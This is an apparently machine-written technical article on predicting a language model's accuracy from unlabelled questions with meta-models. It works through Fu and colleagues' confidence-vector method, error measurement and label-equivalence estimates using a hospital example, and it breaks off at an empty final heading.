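# Predicting a language model's question-answering accuracy from unlabelled data with meta-models

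## What does it mean to estimate a language model's accuracy without labels?

A language model's accuracy on a set of questions is the share it answers correctly. Measuring it normally requires labels, meaning an answer key to compare the model's answers against. Accuracy estimation without labels aims to estimate the same figure when no answer key exists. One way is to train a meta-model, a small regression model that predicts accuracy from a summary of signals from the language model, chiefly its confidence in its answers. The meta-model learns how these signals relate to accuracy by training on other datasets that have answer keys.

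Suppose a hospital team has 1,000 medical questions from its staff and a language model that could answer them all in an afternoon, but no budget for specialists to write reference answers. Before building anything, the team needs to know whether about 45% or about 85% of the model's answers would be right. A law firm with a backlog of client questions is in the same position. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, the founding study of the meta-model approach for language models, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) give medical and legal questions as examples of data that is too expensive to label. They also point out that a model that needs almost no labelled data is most attractive where labels are expensive, which is also where nobody can afford to check it.

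Scores on other tasks are a poor substitute, because the same model can do well on trivia that most people would fail and score near zero on simple spelling or text-editing tasks. The team could have a stronger model grade the answers, which *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) describes as the standard way to monitor chat systems. But each graded answer adds to the bill, and without expert answers the team cannot tell how often the grader is wrong about medicine. The team could also ask a model to guess the accuracy. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 the name of an AI system and a few questions from a benchmark, and asks what fraction of the benchmark that system gets right. A meta-model instead estimates accuracy from the probabilities that the tested model produced on the questions at hand.

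### The task and its inputs

Fu and colleagues define the task by four inputs: a language model $M$; a collection of seen datasets $D_1, \dots, D_r$, each with questions and correct answers, typically at least 100 of them; a prompt $c$; and a target dataset $D_{\text{test}}$, which has questions only. The output is a single number, the estimated accuracy of $M$ on the target under that prompt:

$$(M,\ \{D_1,\dots,D_r\},\ c,\ D_{\text{test}}) \;\longmapsto\; \widehat{\text{acc}}$$

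A smaller gap $|\text{acc} - \widehat{\text{acc}}|$ means a better estimate. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, state the goal in the same way and divide the methods into two groups. Meta-model-free methods turn a signal directly into an estimate, for instance by using the average confidence as the estimated accuracy. Meta-model-based methods learn the relation between signal and accuracy from datasets with known results.

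The hospital can't calculate that gap because it doesn't know the model's true accuracy. Researchers calculate it by using datasets that have answer keys, which they withhold from the estimator until it has made its estimate. Fu and colleagues did this with 91 public datasets, including the professional law and professional medicine exams in MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice tests. These exams are fairly similar to the cases that motivate the work.

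Only the target dataset is unlabelled. Training the meta-model takes a lot of labelled data, because running the language model on a whole dataset under one prompt yields a single training example, even if the dataset has a thousand questions. That example pairs a summary of the signals with the model's accuracy. The method saves money only because other people have already paid for the answer keys of public benchmarks. Someone still has to run the language model on all of these benchmarks, and the experiments of Fu and colleagues, which covered four language models, took around 2,000 hours of GPU time.

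Even the target dataset needs a few labels. In Fu and colleagues' set-up, the prompt for each target dataset contains three to five solved examples from that dataset. The hospital would still need a specialist to answer a handful of questions, though not hundreds.

### Probabilities, prompts and scores

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and these probabilities sum to one. Software usually reports their logarithms. A probability of 0.9 has a logarithm of about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6. All the confidence signals that a meta-model uses come from these numbers, so the method requires access to them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that some vendors, including OpenAI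 and DeepSeek, also return log probabilities through their APIs. However, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro note that commercial services return them for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

Fu and colleagues obtain answers by few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning. The prompt contains a few questions with their answers, then a new question, which the model answers by continuing the text. The model's weights do not change. One of their sample prompts begins with a multiple-choice question about the second most common element in the solar system and its answer, helium. The new question is which planet has the Great Red Spot. The prompt lists four planets and ends where the answer should go.

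A model's accuracy on a dataset can change considerably with the choice of solved examples in the prompt and the wording of the request, which is why the definition includes $c$. Strictly speaking, a model has an accuracy on a dataset only under a given prompt, and an estimate made for one prompt may not hold for another.

The planet question is a closed-set question: the answer has to come from a fixed list of options. Fu and colleagues score such questions by exact match, one point if the chosen option is the correct one and zero otherwise, and the dataset-level accuracy is the average. An open-ended question leaves the model to write the answer itself. An example from their prompts asks for the first overall pick in the 2011 NBA draft, and the reference answer is "Kyrie Irving". Exact match would be harsh here, since a correct answer can take many forms, so they use the F1 score, which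 measures the overlap in words:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "Kyrie Irving" and the model writes only "Irving", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If it writes "It was Kyrie Irving", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is still 0.67, although the answer is complete and correct. A mean F1 of 30% therefore does not imply that 30% of the answers were right.

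Hu and colleagues score open-ended answers by recall alone, which would give these two answers 0.5 and 1. So when answers are free text, a five-point error in their study and a five-point error in Fu and colleagues' study are errors in estimating different quantities.

### One figure for the dataset, no verdict on single answers

A method can estimate dataset-level accuracy well without detecting which answers are wrong, and the reverse is also true. Suppose the hospital's model gets 620 of the 1,000 questions right. A scorer that gives every answer a 0.62 chance of being correct estimates the accuracy exactly but is useless for finding the errors. Another scorer that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.7 to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its average score is about 0.82, roughly 20 percentage points too high.

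Real models show the same disconnect. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained classifiers to predict whether each answer was correct, then averaged the predictions over each benchmark to estimate accuracy. They tested this on nine language models and ten science and mathematics benchmarks. For each pairing of a model with a benchmark left out of training, they compared the error of the estimate with the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The two were almost unrelated. One explained 0.5% of the variation in the other under one choice of training benchmarks and 9.7% under another. Some estimates were close even where the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong. They attribute this to errors on single answers cancelling in the average, provided the errors do not lean in one direction.

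The hospital may get a usable overall figure from signals far too noisy to judge any one answer. But if the estimate is 80%, the hospital can expect about 200 wrong answers and can't tell from the estimate which they are.

### From image classifiers to language models

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, used regression to predict the accuracy of smaller text classifiers before the method was applied to large language models. They trained sentiment classifiers on reviews from one domain, measured how much reviews from another domain differed, and fitted a line from that difference to the drop in accuracy. Predictions using their best measure were off by 2.15 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 for always guessing the mean drop. As in the setup described above, fitting the line required labelled data from several other domains but none from the target domain.

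Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, gave the problem the general form that Fu and colleagues' method shares. They worked with image classifiers and treated each dataset as one example in an ordinary regression. The input was a set of statistics about the dataset, computed from the classifier's internal features, and the value to predict was the classifier's accuracy on it. One of these statistics was the Fréchet distance between the dataset and the classifier's training set,

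$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_{\text{train}} - \mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{train}} + \Sigma - 2(\Sigma_{\text{train}}\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and the covariance of the features. The farther a dataset lay from the training set, the lower the accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

The regression needs many datasets to train on, but very few real image datasets share the same classes. Deng and Zheng therefore made new datasets from one labelled set of images by replacing the backgrounds and applying random combinations of changes such as rotation and brightness. The original labels still apply, since a slightly rotated 7 is still a 7. For handwritten digits, they made 3,000 datasets and used 2,000 of them to train the regression.

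Deng and Zheng then tested their regression on real data. On one collection of digits the classifier's true accuracy was 25.5% and the estimate was 27.5%; on another both were 64.1%. On three collections of photographs the typical error was about 3 points. A much cruder rule, which counts an image as correctly classified if the top class has a probability above 0.7, had an error of only 1.5 points on the photographs but 18 points on the digits. Five real datasets are too few for a thorough test. Deng and Zheng also warned that the regression would still output an accuracy for a target dataset with entirely different classes, even though that accuracy would be wrong.

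By 2020, researchers were calling this kind of predictor a "meta-model". *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) uses the term for a lookup table that converts each of a classifier's confidence scores into an expected accuracy and averages the results over a batch. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) presents a similar predictor, built from a list of the data errors and shifts that engineers expect.

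Fu and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2023. Deng and Zheng could measure how far a target dataset was from the training set, but a large language model's pre-training data are usually unknown. Hu and colleagues put this first among the reasons why the older methods do not simply carry over, and add that most of those methods target classification, while language models mostly generate text. Fu and colleagues replaced the distance with the model's confidence on the questions themselves, condensed into a fixed-length list of numbers called the confidence vector. Some newer work still compares datasets when a training set is available. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) and *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026), which covers models that translate questions into database queries, both predict accuracy from the difference between training and target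 data.

The seen datasets also differ from the source data in the image work. There, the classifier had learned from the source data, and the target was "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike what the classifier had trained on. Fu and colleagues' language models had not been fine-tuned on any of the datasets, so the researchers instead call tasks "seen" or "unseen" according to whether they were in the meta-model's training data. A seen dataset is as new to the language model as the target is, apart from any questions that appeared in its pre-training text. Fu and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, partly because that training might have included the datasets in the experiment. This kept the comparison clean, but it also means that their results concern a kind of model that few people now use directly.

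Deng and Zheng's artificial datasets all showed the same classes under different distortions. Fu and colleagues' datasets differ in subject, difficulty and style of question, so their method relies on the assumption that a given pattern of confidence means roughly the same accuracy on all of them. If the language model is as confident in its wrong answers about drug interactions as in its right answers about history, the estimate for the hospital will be too high, and no one could detect the mistake from the confidence scores alone. Fu and colleagues found that their estimates were on average about as accurate as estimates from 40 labelled examples per task, but none of the methods they tried, including their own, was reliable in every setting.

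## How is a set of confidence scores turned into an accuracy estimate?

Fu and colleagues give every answer a confidence score, condense a dataset's scores into a confidence vector, and use a regression to estimate accuracy from that vector.

### Scores for multiple-choice answers

For a closed-set question, the score is the probability of the option the model chose, divided by the total probability of all the options:

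$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\hat y}}{\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}p_y},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_{y\in\mathcal Y}p_y$$

Here $\mathcal Y$ is the set of options and $\hat y$ is the most probable one. In the planet question, suppose the model gives the label for Jupiter a probability of 0.50 and the other three labels 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The remaining 0.20 goes to text that isn't an option, such as a line break. The score is 0.50/0.80, or 0.625.

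Without the division, the score would understate the confidence of a model that put some probability on writing "Jupiter" instead of the label. But the division can also hide a failure. If the four labels had probabilities of 0.005, 0.0015, 0.001 and 0.0005, the score would again be 0.625, although the model gave more than 99% of its probability to something else. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports a failure of this kind in models rating the intensity of emotions in recordings. One family of models gave almost no probability to any valid point on the scale, and performed very badly.

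The score also has a minimum, because the chosen option is the most probable one. Its share must be at least one divided by the number of options (0.25 with four options, 0.5 with two). One of Fu and colleagues' collections mixes two-option datasets such as COPA with five-option ones such as CommonsenseQA. A score of 0.5 means that the model has no preference on a COPA question, but that it clearly prefers one option on a CommonsenseQA question.

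*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) computes the same score by applying a softmax to the log probabilities of the option labels. Each label is a single token, and the prompt ends with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:". A softmax exponentiates each number and divides each result by their sum, so the score is identical to the one from the formula above.

Confidence scores are less useful when a model writes out its reasoning first, as many current models do, because the reasoning usually reveals the answer before the model picks an option. *Computational emotion analysis* reports the same ratio for three reasoning models. Nearly all the scores were close to 1.0 with reasoning switched on, and they were spread out with little or no reasoning. In an example from *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026), a model that takes images as well as text answers "3 inches" instead of 2,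 both with and without reasoning, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning converges on it. In the paper's tests, reasoning typically raised accuracy but made the probabilities of the answer tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Both studies used multimodal models, and neither tried to estimate dataset-level accuracy, but their findings have a fairly clear implication for meta-models. If the scores are near 1.0 on every dataset, the regression has little to distinguish the datasets by and can do little better than guess the average accuracy. Welch and colleagues did find a signal that remained informative under reasoning, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one, but it requires generating ten answers to every question.

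### Scores for free-text answers

An open-ended question has no list of options to divide by. Here Fu and colleagues use the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer that the model generated:

$$s(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\log p_t(\hat y_t)$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution at that step. A high NLL means low confidence, the reverse of the closed-set score.

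Every token adds to the sum, so the NLL grows with the length of the answer. Suppose the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, which adds about 0.105 per token. A three-token answer then has an NLL of 0.32 and a twelve-token answer has an NLL of 1.26, although the probability per token is the same. A dataset that asks for full names will therefore tend to have higher NLLs than one that asks for years, even if the model answers both equally accurately.

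The obvious remedy is to divide by length. Perplexity does this:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat y|}\log p_t(\hat y_t)\right)$$

Both answers in the example have a perplexity of 1.11. Fu and colleagues tried perplexity and found that NLL worked better, but they give neither figures nor a reason. One argument for the plain sum is that dividing by length assumes that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length, as *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) points out. This assumption is only sometimes approximately true. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also warns that normalising by length can introduce a new bias.

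Length may also be informative, if a model tends to write more when it is getting a problem wrong. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared summed NLL with NLL averaged over tokens on worked solutions to mathematics problems. For GPT-OSS 20B on the MATH benchmark, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher summed NLL than a randomly chosen right one 91% of the time, but a higher average NLL only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. The gap was narrower for Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, at 81% for the sum and 70% for the average.

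Such a result suggests that the sum may mostly be an indirect measure of length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested a related score, the lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. The test used 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, all from one small reasoning model. On competition problems, choosing the shorter of two solutions to the same problem picked out the correct one 71.5% of the time, while choosing the one with the higher confidence score did so 58.5% of the time. On school problems, the figures were 63.6% and 62.5%. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length explained, the rest was no better than chance on either set.

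That score isn't a summed NLL, and a single 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak evidence. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also found, on real chat conversations, that their signal did not just measure response length. In any case, length can have only a limited effect in Fu and colleagues' own experiments, because they kept at most the first 16 tokens of each answer and cut it at the first line break. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the NLL can't exceed 1.7. It can grow much larger when answers run to several thousand tokens, so a meta-model trained on short-answer datasets could underestimate the accuracy of a model that tends to write long answers.

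### The confidence vector

Datasets have different numbers of questions, but a regression needs inputs of a fixed size. So Fu and colleagues sort the $n$ scores of a dataset from lowest to highest, $s_1\le\dots\le s_n$, and read off $d$ evenly spaced values. Entry $i$ of the confidence vector is the score at position $q=n\,i/d$. If $q$ falls between two scores, the entry is a weighted mix of both (linear interpolation):

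$$v_i=s_{\lfloor q\rfloor}+(q-\lfloor q\rfloor)\,\bigl(s_{\lceil q\rceil}-s_{\lfloor q\rfloor}\bigr)$$

where $\lfloor q\rfloor$ and $\lceil q\rceil$ are $q$ rounded down and up. Entry $i$ is thus roughly the percentile at the fraction $i/d$. (Fu and colleagues' text has $i/|D|$ at this point, which doesn't match their own formula.)

Suppose the hospital has eight nursing questions with four options each, and the model's sorted scores are 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. With $d=5$, the positions are 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8.

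| Entry | Position | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.30 + 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.30) | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.55 + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.55) | 0.56 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.60 + 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.60) | 0.68 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 0.80 + 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.80) | 0.84 |
| 5 | 8 | the eighth score | 0.95 |

The confidence vector is (0.36, 0.56, 0.68, 0.84, 0.95). The last entry is always the highest score in the dataset. This is harmless with closed-set scores, but with NLLs the highest score belongs to the least confident answer, so a single rambling reply can change the last entry substantially.

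In a second example, eight pharmacy questions have scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. The mean is 0.65, the same as for nursing, but the vector is (0.30, 0.33, 0.83, 0.98, 1.00). The model is moderately sure of most nursing questions, whereas it is nearly certain about half the pharmacy questions and close to guessing on the rest.

If the scores were perfectly calibrated, so that the model got 65% of the answers with a score of 0.65 right and likewise at every other level, this difference wouldn't matter. The expected accuracy would equal the mean confidence, 65%, on both sets. But suppose the model is calibrated below 0.9 and overconfident above it, so that it gets only 75% of the answers with scores of 0.9 or more right. Nursing has two such answers and pharmacy has four, so the expected accuracy is about 61% on nursing and 54% on pharmacy, even though the mean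 confidence is the same. A regression given only the mean has to produce the same estimate for both sets, whereas one given the whole vector can learn to lower its estimate when many of the scores are very high. It can also learn the minimum score set by the number of options, since no entry for a two-option dataset is ever below 0.5.

The use of percentiles predates large language models. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues deliberately damaged test data, for instance by deleting values, and recorded a classifier's accuracy and summary statistics of its outputs, such as percentiles, on each damaged copy. A regression that predicted accuracy from these statistics was off by about one percentage point in most cases. This task was easier, though, because each test set was a damaged version of familiar data and the kind of damage was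 known in advance.

Fu and colleagues set $d$ to 20 for MMLU, where many of the datasets have only about 100 test questions, and to 100 for their other two collections, where they tested on 1,000 questions per dataset. The interpolation hardly matters at those sizes. With 1,000 scores and $d=100$, for example, the vector is every tenth score.

The choice of $d$ made little difference to the error in the one setting where it was varied, OPT-13B on 21 multiple-choice datasets. The number of unlabelled questions mattered more, and increasing it from 200 to 1,000 cut the average error from 3.92 to 2.56 percentage points. The hospital should therefore run the model on all 1,000 of its questions if it has the computing time, since the extra questions need no labelling.

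Fu and colleagues also tried an embedding vector, built from the language model's internal activations, and a combined vector that joins the confidence and embedding vectors. The rest of the procedure is the same for all three vectors.

### From labelled datasets to training rows

Each row of the meta-model's training data pairs the confidence vector of one seen dataset under one prompt with the true accuracy. Fu and colleagues use $K$ prompts on each of $r$ seen datasets, which gives $r\times K$ rows. They randomly draw a new set of solved examples for each prompt, and for MMLU they also vary the wording of the introduction.

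The toy example below uses invented numbers for three seen datasets and two prompts, which gives six rows. The last column gives the Euclidean distance between the row's vector and the nursing vector (the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries).

| Seen dataset | Prompt | Confidence vector | True accuracy | Distance to nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1 | (0.38, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.96) | 62% | 0.03 |
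| History | 2 | (0.35, 0.53, 0.69, 0.86, 0.97) | 60% | 0.04 |
| Nutrition | 1 | (0.33, 0.48, 0.62, 0.80, 0.93) | 54% | 0.11 |
| Nutrition | 2 | (0.34, 0.50, 0.63, 0.78, 0.94) | 55% | 0.10 |
| Law | 1 | (0.30, 0.34, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85) | 41% | 0.42 |
| Law | 2 | (0.31, 0.36, 0.46, 0.62, 0.83) | 40% | 0.39 |

The simplest of Fu and colleagues' meta-models, nearest-neighbour regression, averages the accuracies of the rows closest to the target. (They also tried a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.) With three neighbours, the rows closest to the nursing questions are the two history rows and the second nutrition row, so the estimate is (62 + 60 + 55)/3 = 59%. This is close to the accuracy of about 61% expected under the overconfidence assumed above.

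The same procedure on the pharmacy questions also gives 59%, about five points too high. The three closest rows are the two history rows and the first nutrition row, at distances of 0.28 to 0.32. None of them is much like pharmacy, because no seen dataset has that split between near-certainty and guessing. The regression still returns an estimate. Users can't spot the problem from the estimate alone, but they could at least check the distances, which are several times as large for pharmacy as for nursing.

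### How many examples does the meta-model really have?

The real experiments seem to have plenty of rows. Fu and colleagues used 150 prompts for each of the 57 MMLU datasets and 60 for each of the other 34 datasets. That makes 10,590 rows per language model and, over four models, the 42,360 observations they report.

But the 150 rows from one MMLU dataset all come from the same questions and the same language model. Only the prompt differs, so the rows are nearly identical, like the two history rows in the table. With 60 or 150 prompts per dataset, a target's three nearest neighbours may well be one dataset under three prompts. The estimate is then just the model's accuracy on that dataset.

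Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If $N$ observations come in groups of $K$, and observations within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. Ten seen datasets with 60 prompts each give 600 rows. At a correlation of 0.9, those are worth about 11 independent rows, and even at 0.5 they are worth only about 20. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is no more than a rough guide for a regression, but the effective sample size is clearly much nearer to the number of datasets than to the number of rows.

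The meta-model could in principle learn from the extra prompts how accuracy changes with the prompt, but in practice it learned rather little. When Fu and colleagues used their XGBoost meta-model to choose the best prompt for each dataset, the chosen prompt's gain over the average accuracy of all prompts was, on average, only 15.6% of the actual best prompt's gain.

Near-copies can also make test results misleadingly good. If some rows from a dataset are in the training data and others are in the test data, the meta-model only has to recognise a dataset it was trained on. Fu and colleagues avoid this in their main results by splitting each collection into five groups of whole datasets and testing on one group at a time. They are less careful within the training data, where they hold out a random 20% to decide when to stop training the neural network. If that 20% is a random set of rows, as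 their description suggests, most of the held-out rows have near-copies among the rest, so the check is a poor measure of performance on unseen datasets.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's experiments support the same conclusion. Each of their training rows was a single answer, so even one benchmark provided many rows. Training on one benchmark still gave median errors of 20 to 27 percentage points across their nine language models, compared with 6 to 16 points when training on four. Many rows from a single benchmark were therefore not enough, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because adding benchmarks also added answers.

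### Why free text needs its own meta-model

Fu and colleagues never train a meta-model on closed-set datasets to predict accuracy on open-ended ones, or the other way round. The vectors have the same length but the entries mean different things. An entry of 0.9 in a closed-set vector comes from an answer that the model strongly preferred. An NLL of 0.9 comes from an answer to which the model gave a probability of $e^{-0.9}$, or about 41%. Closed-set vectors run from the least to the most confident answer, and NLL vectors run from the most to the least. NLLs also have no upper limit. (Fu and colleagues give their range as minus infinity to zero, but that is the range of the log-likelihood before the sign change.)

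Converting each NLL back into a probability would put the scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating more confidence. However, answer length would still affect the scores, and the target would still be a mean F1 score instead of a share of exact matches.

The separation leaves little training data for open-ended questions, because Fu and colleagues had only 13 such datasets. They held out a fifth of these for testing, so each free-text meta-model learned from ten or eleven datasets, all of short factual questions. A hospital that wants paragraph-length answers about patient care would have to collect its own labelled datasets with answers of that kind.

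## How is the estimation error measured, and how many labels is an estimate worth?

Fu and colleagues measure a meta-model's error as the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. They also calculate the error of estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample of the target questions. Comparing the two errors shows roughly how much labelling a meta-model could avoid.

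### Mean absolute error

Fu and colleagues start with the absolute error for one dataset $D$ under one prompt $c$. They average it over all the test prompts $C_D$ for that dataset, and then average the results over all the datasets $\mathcal T$ in the collection:

$$\text{err}_D=\frac{1}{|C_D|}\sum_{c\in C_D}\left|\text{acc}_{D,c}-\widehat{\text{acc}}_{D,c}\right|,\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{D\in\mathcal T}\text{err}_D$$

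Suppose a meta-model estimates accuracy on the nursing questions at 59% under one prompt and 58% under another, and the true figures are 62% and 57%. The absolute errors are 3 points and 1 point, which average 2. If the absolute errors on the pharmacy questions are 5 and 9 points, they average 7, and the MAE over both datasets is 4.5 points. Each dataset has the same weight, regardless of its size. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, because the MAE averages absolute errors.

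### Holding out whole datasets

Fu and colleagues use a form of five-fold cross-validation, splitting whole datasets into five groups. They test the meta-model on each group in turn after training it on the other four, then average the five results. The 57 MMLU datasets give groups of 11 or 12, but the 13 free-text datasets give groups of only two or three, so one unusual dataset can change a group's result considerably.

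A random split of the rows would have put about 48 of a dataset's 60 near-identical rows in the training data, so the regressors would have seen its accuracy during training. In another field, *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026) reports that classifiers' scores fell by 15 to 37 percentage points when the researchers kept all the examples from one document on the same side of the split. Tree-based models lost the most, because they can memorise a document's peculiarities, and logistic regression lost the least. Two of Fu and colleagues' regressors, XGBoost and nearest neighbours, also memorise well, so a random split would probably have distorted the comparison between regressors as well as the measured error.

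The effect was smaller but still clear in a related study of language models, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023). It predicted scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, from the model's family and size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. With a random split of 56,143 records, the best regressor explained more than 95% of the variance in the scores. This fell to 86% when every record that paired certain model families with certain tasks was held out. In the random split, the training data often included the same model on the same task with one more or one fewer solved example.

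Extra prompts add little to the reliability of the test or to the training data. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) similarly explains that when radio recordings are cut into segments, the number of recordings counts rather than the number of segments.

Their split can also separate near-copies. The multiple-choice collection includes two versions of the QuaRTz questions, one with background knowledge and one without, as well as the middle-school and high-school parts of the RACE reading test. When one of a pair is in the test group, the other is usually in the training data. The hospital's own questions are unlikely to have a near-copy there, so the error in its estimate could be larger than the published figures.

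A smaller leak affects the embedding vectors. Fu and colleagues shorten them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and they fit it on all the datasets, including the test datasets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists this as a form of data leakage. It is probably fairly harmless here, because PCA uses no accuracies and a real user would already have the target questions. The leak doesn't affect the confidence vectors, which don't involve PCA.

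### The error of a small labelled sample

The hospital could also ask its specialists to answer a few dozen randomly chosen questions, and use the model's accuracy on those as the estimate. Fu and colleagues call this the oracle and compare every other method with it. They took the idea from *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022), which found it "a surprisingly strong baseline" for predicting how models perform on unfamiliar data.

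Its expected error follows from basic statistics. If the true accuracy is $p$, a randomly chosen answer scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ independent scores has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting alongside every evaluation result. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected absolute error from $n$ labels is therefore

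$$\mathbb E\,|\hat p-p|\;\approx\;0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Labels | Expected error at 30% accuracy | Expected error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.9 points | 14.1 points |
| 16 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 128 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The normal approximation is slightly too high for the smallest samples. The exact error for 8 labels at 50% accuracy is 13.7 points. Halving the error takes four times as many labels.

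The formula assumes a random sample. If the specialists label 32 questions about only four patients, answers about the same patient will tend to be right or wrong together, and the sample is worth less than a random sample of 32. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times as large after accounting for this grouping.

Fu and colleagues report somewhat lower errors than the formula predicts. For both OPT models, the error is 5.58 points with 32 labels on MMLU, where their average accuracy was about 27% and the formula gives 6.3 points. With 128 labels on the other multiple-choice collection, the error for both is 2.76 points, compared with 3.3 points from the formula at their average accuracy of about 33%.

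Sampling without replacement probably explains much of the gap, although Fu and colleagues don't state that they sampled this way. Once 32 of a dataset's 100 questions have labels, only the other 68 are uncertain. The expected error is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset and $n$ is the number of labels. With 32 labels, this lowers the expected error from 6.3 points to 5.2 for a dataset of 100 questions and to 5.9 for one of 250. The reported 5.58 lies between these values.

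With 128 labels out of 1,000 questions, the same correction lowers the error from 3.3 points to 3.1. Accuracy also varies between datasets, which lowers the figure to about 3.0 because $p(1-p)$ is smaller on average over a range of accuracies than at their mean. If some datasets had fewer than 1,000 questions, that could explain the rest of the difference.

The formula also overestimates the error for free-text answers, because F1 scores include partial credit and so vary less than scores of 0 and 1 with the same mean. Miller warns about this case. For LLaMA-7B, with a mean F1 of 23.7%, the formula gives an error of 8.5 points with 16 labels, while Fu and colleagues report 7.06.

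### From errors to labels

Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of labels that would produce the same error as a meta-model:

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{\text{MAE}^2}$$

with the MAE as a fraction. An error of 5 points is worth about 64 labels if the model's accuracy is 50%, but only about 23 if it is 90%, because a sample of mostly right answers is less noisy. Fu and colleagues' models had average scores between 18% and 51%. For a model that answers most of the questions correctly, a meta-model needs a smaller error to save the same amount of labelling.

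Fu and colleagues don't use this formula. They compare the meta-model's error with the errors measured for particular sample sizes, and round down to the smaller size. If the error falls between those for 32 and 64 labels, their tables show 32. This rule is cautious, but it can give very different errors the same value. On MMLU, the best meta-model had an error of 3.76 points for OPT-6.7B and 5.42 points for LLaMA-7B, and both count as 32 labels.

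For LLaMA-13B on the other multiple-choice collection, the main table lists 8 labels with an error of 13.44 points, but the appendix lists 16 labels with an error of 9.30. Both errors are close to what the formula predicts at 50% accuracy. The tables probably differ because the main table uses the best meta-model, which was off by 11.04 points, and the appendix uses the best method of any kind, which was off by 8.58.

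The headline figure of 40 labels saved per task by a meta-model is the average of the main table's rounded numbers over the twelve settings. Two settings contribute 128 labels each, and without them the average is about 22. Each number is also for the regressor with the lowest test error in that setting, which the hospital couldn't identify in advance.

An estimate can also use both labelled and unlabelled data. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones. They modelled how the scores of several classifiers are distributed for each correct answer, and used this to infer the missing labels. Their error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labelled examples alone. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, this is equivalent to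 having 26 times as many labels, though the 5.1 figure covers other metrics besides accuracy. The method requires several classifiers and a fixed set of classes, so it wouldn't work for free-text answers.

### What a low error can hide

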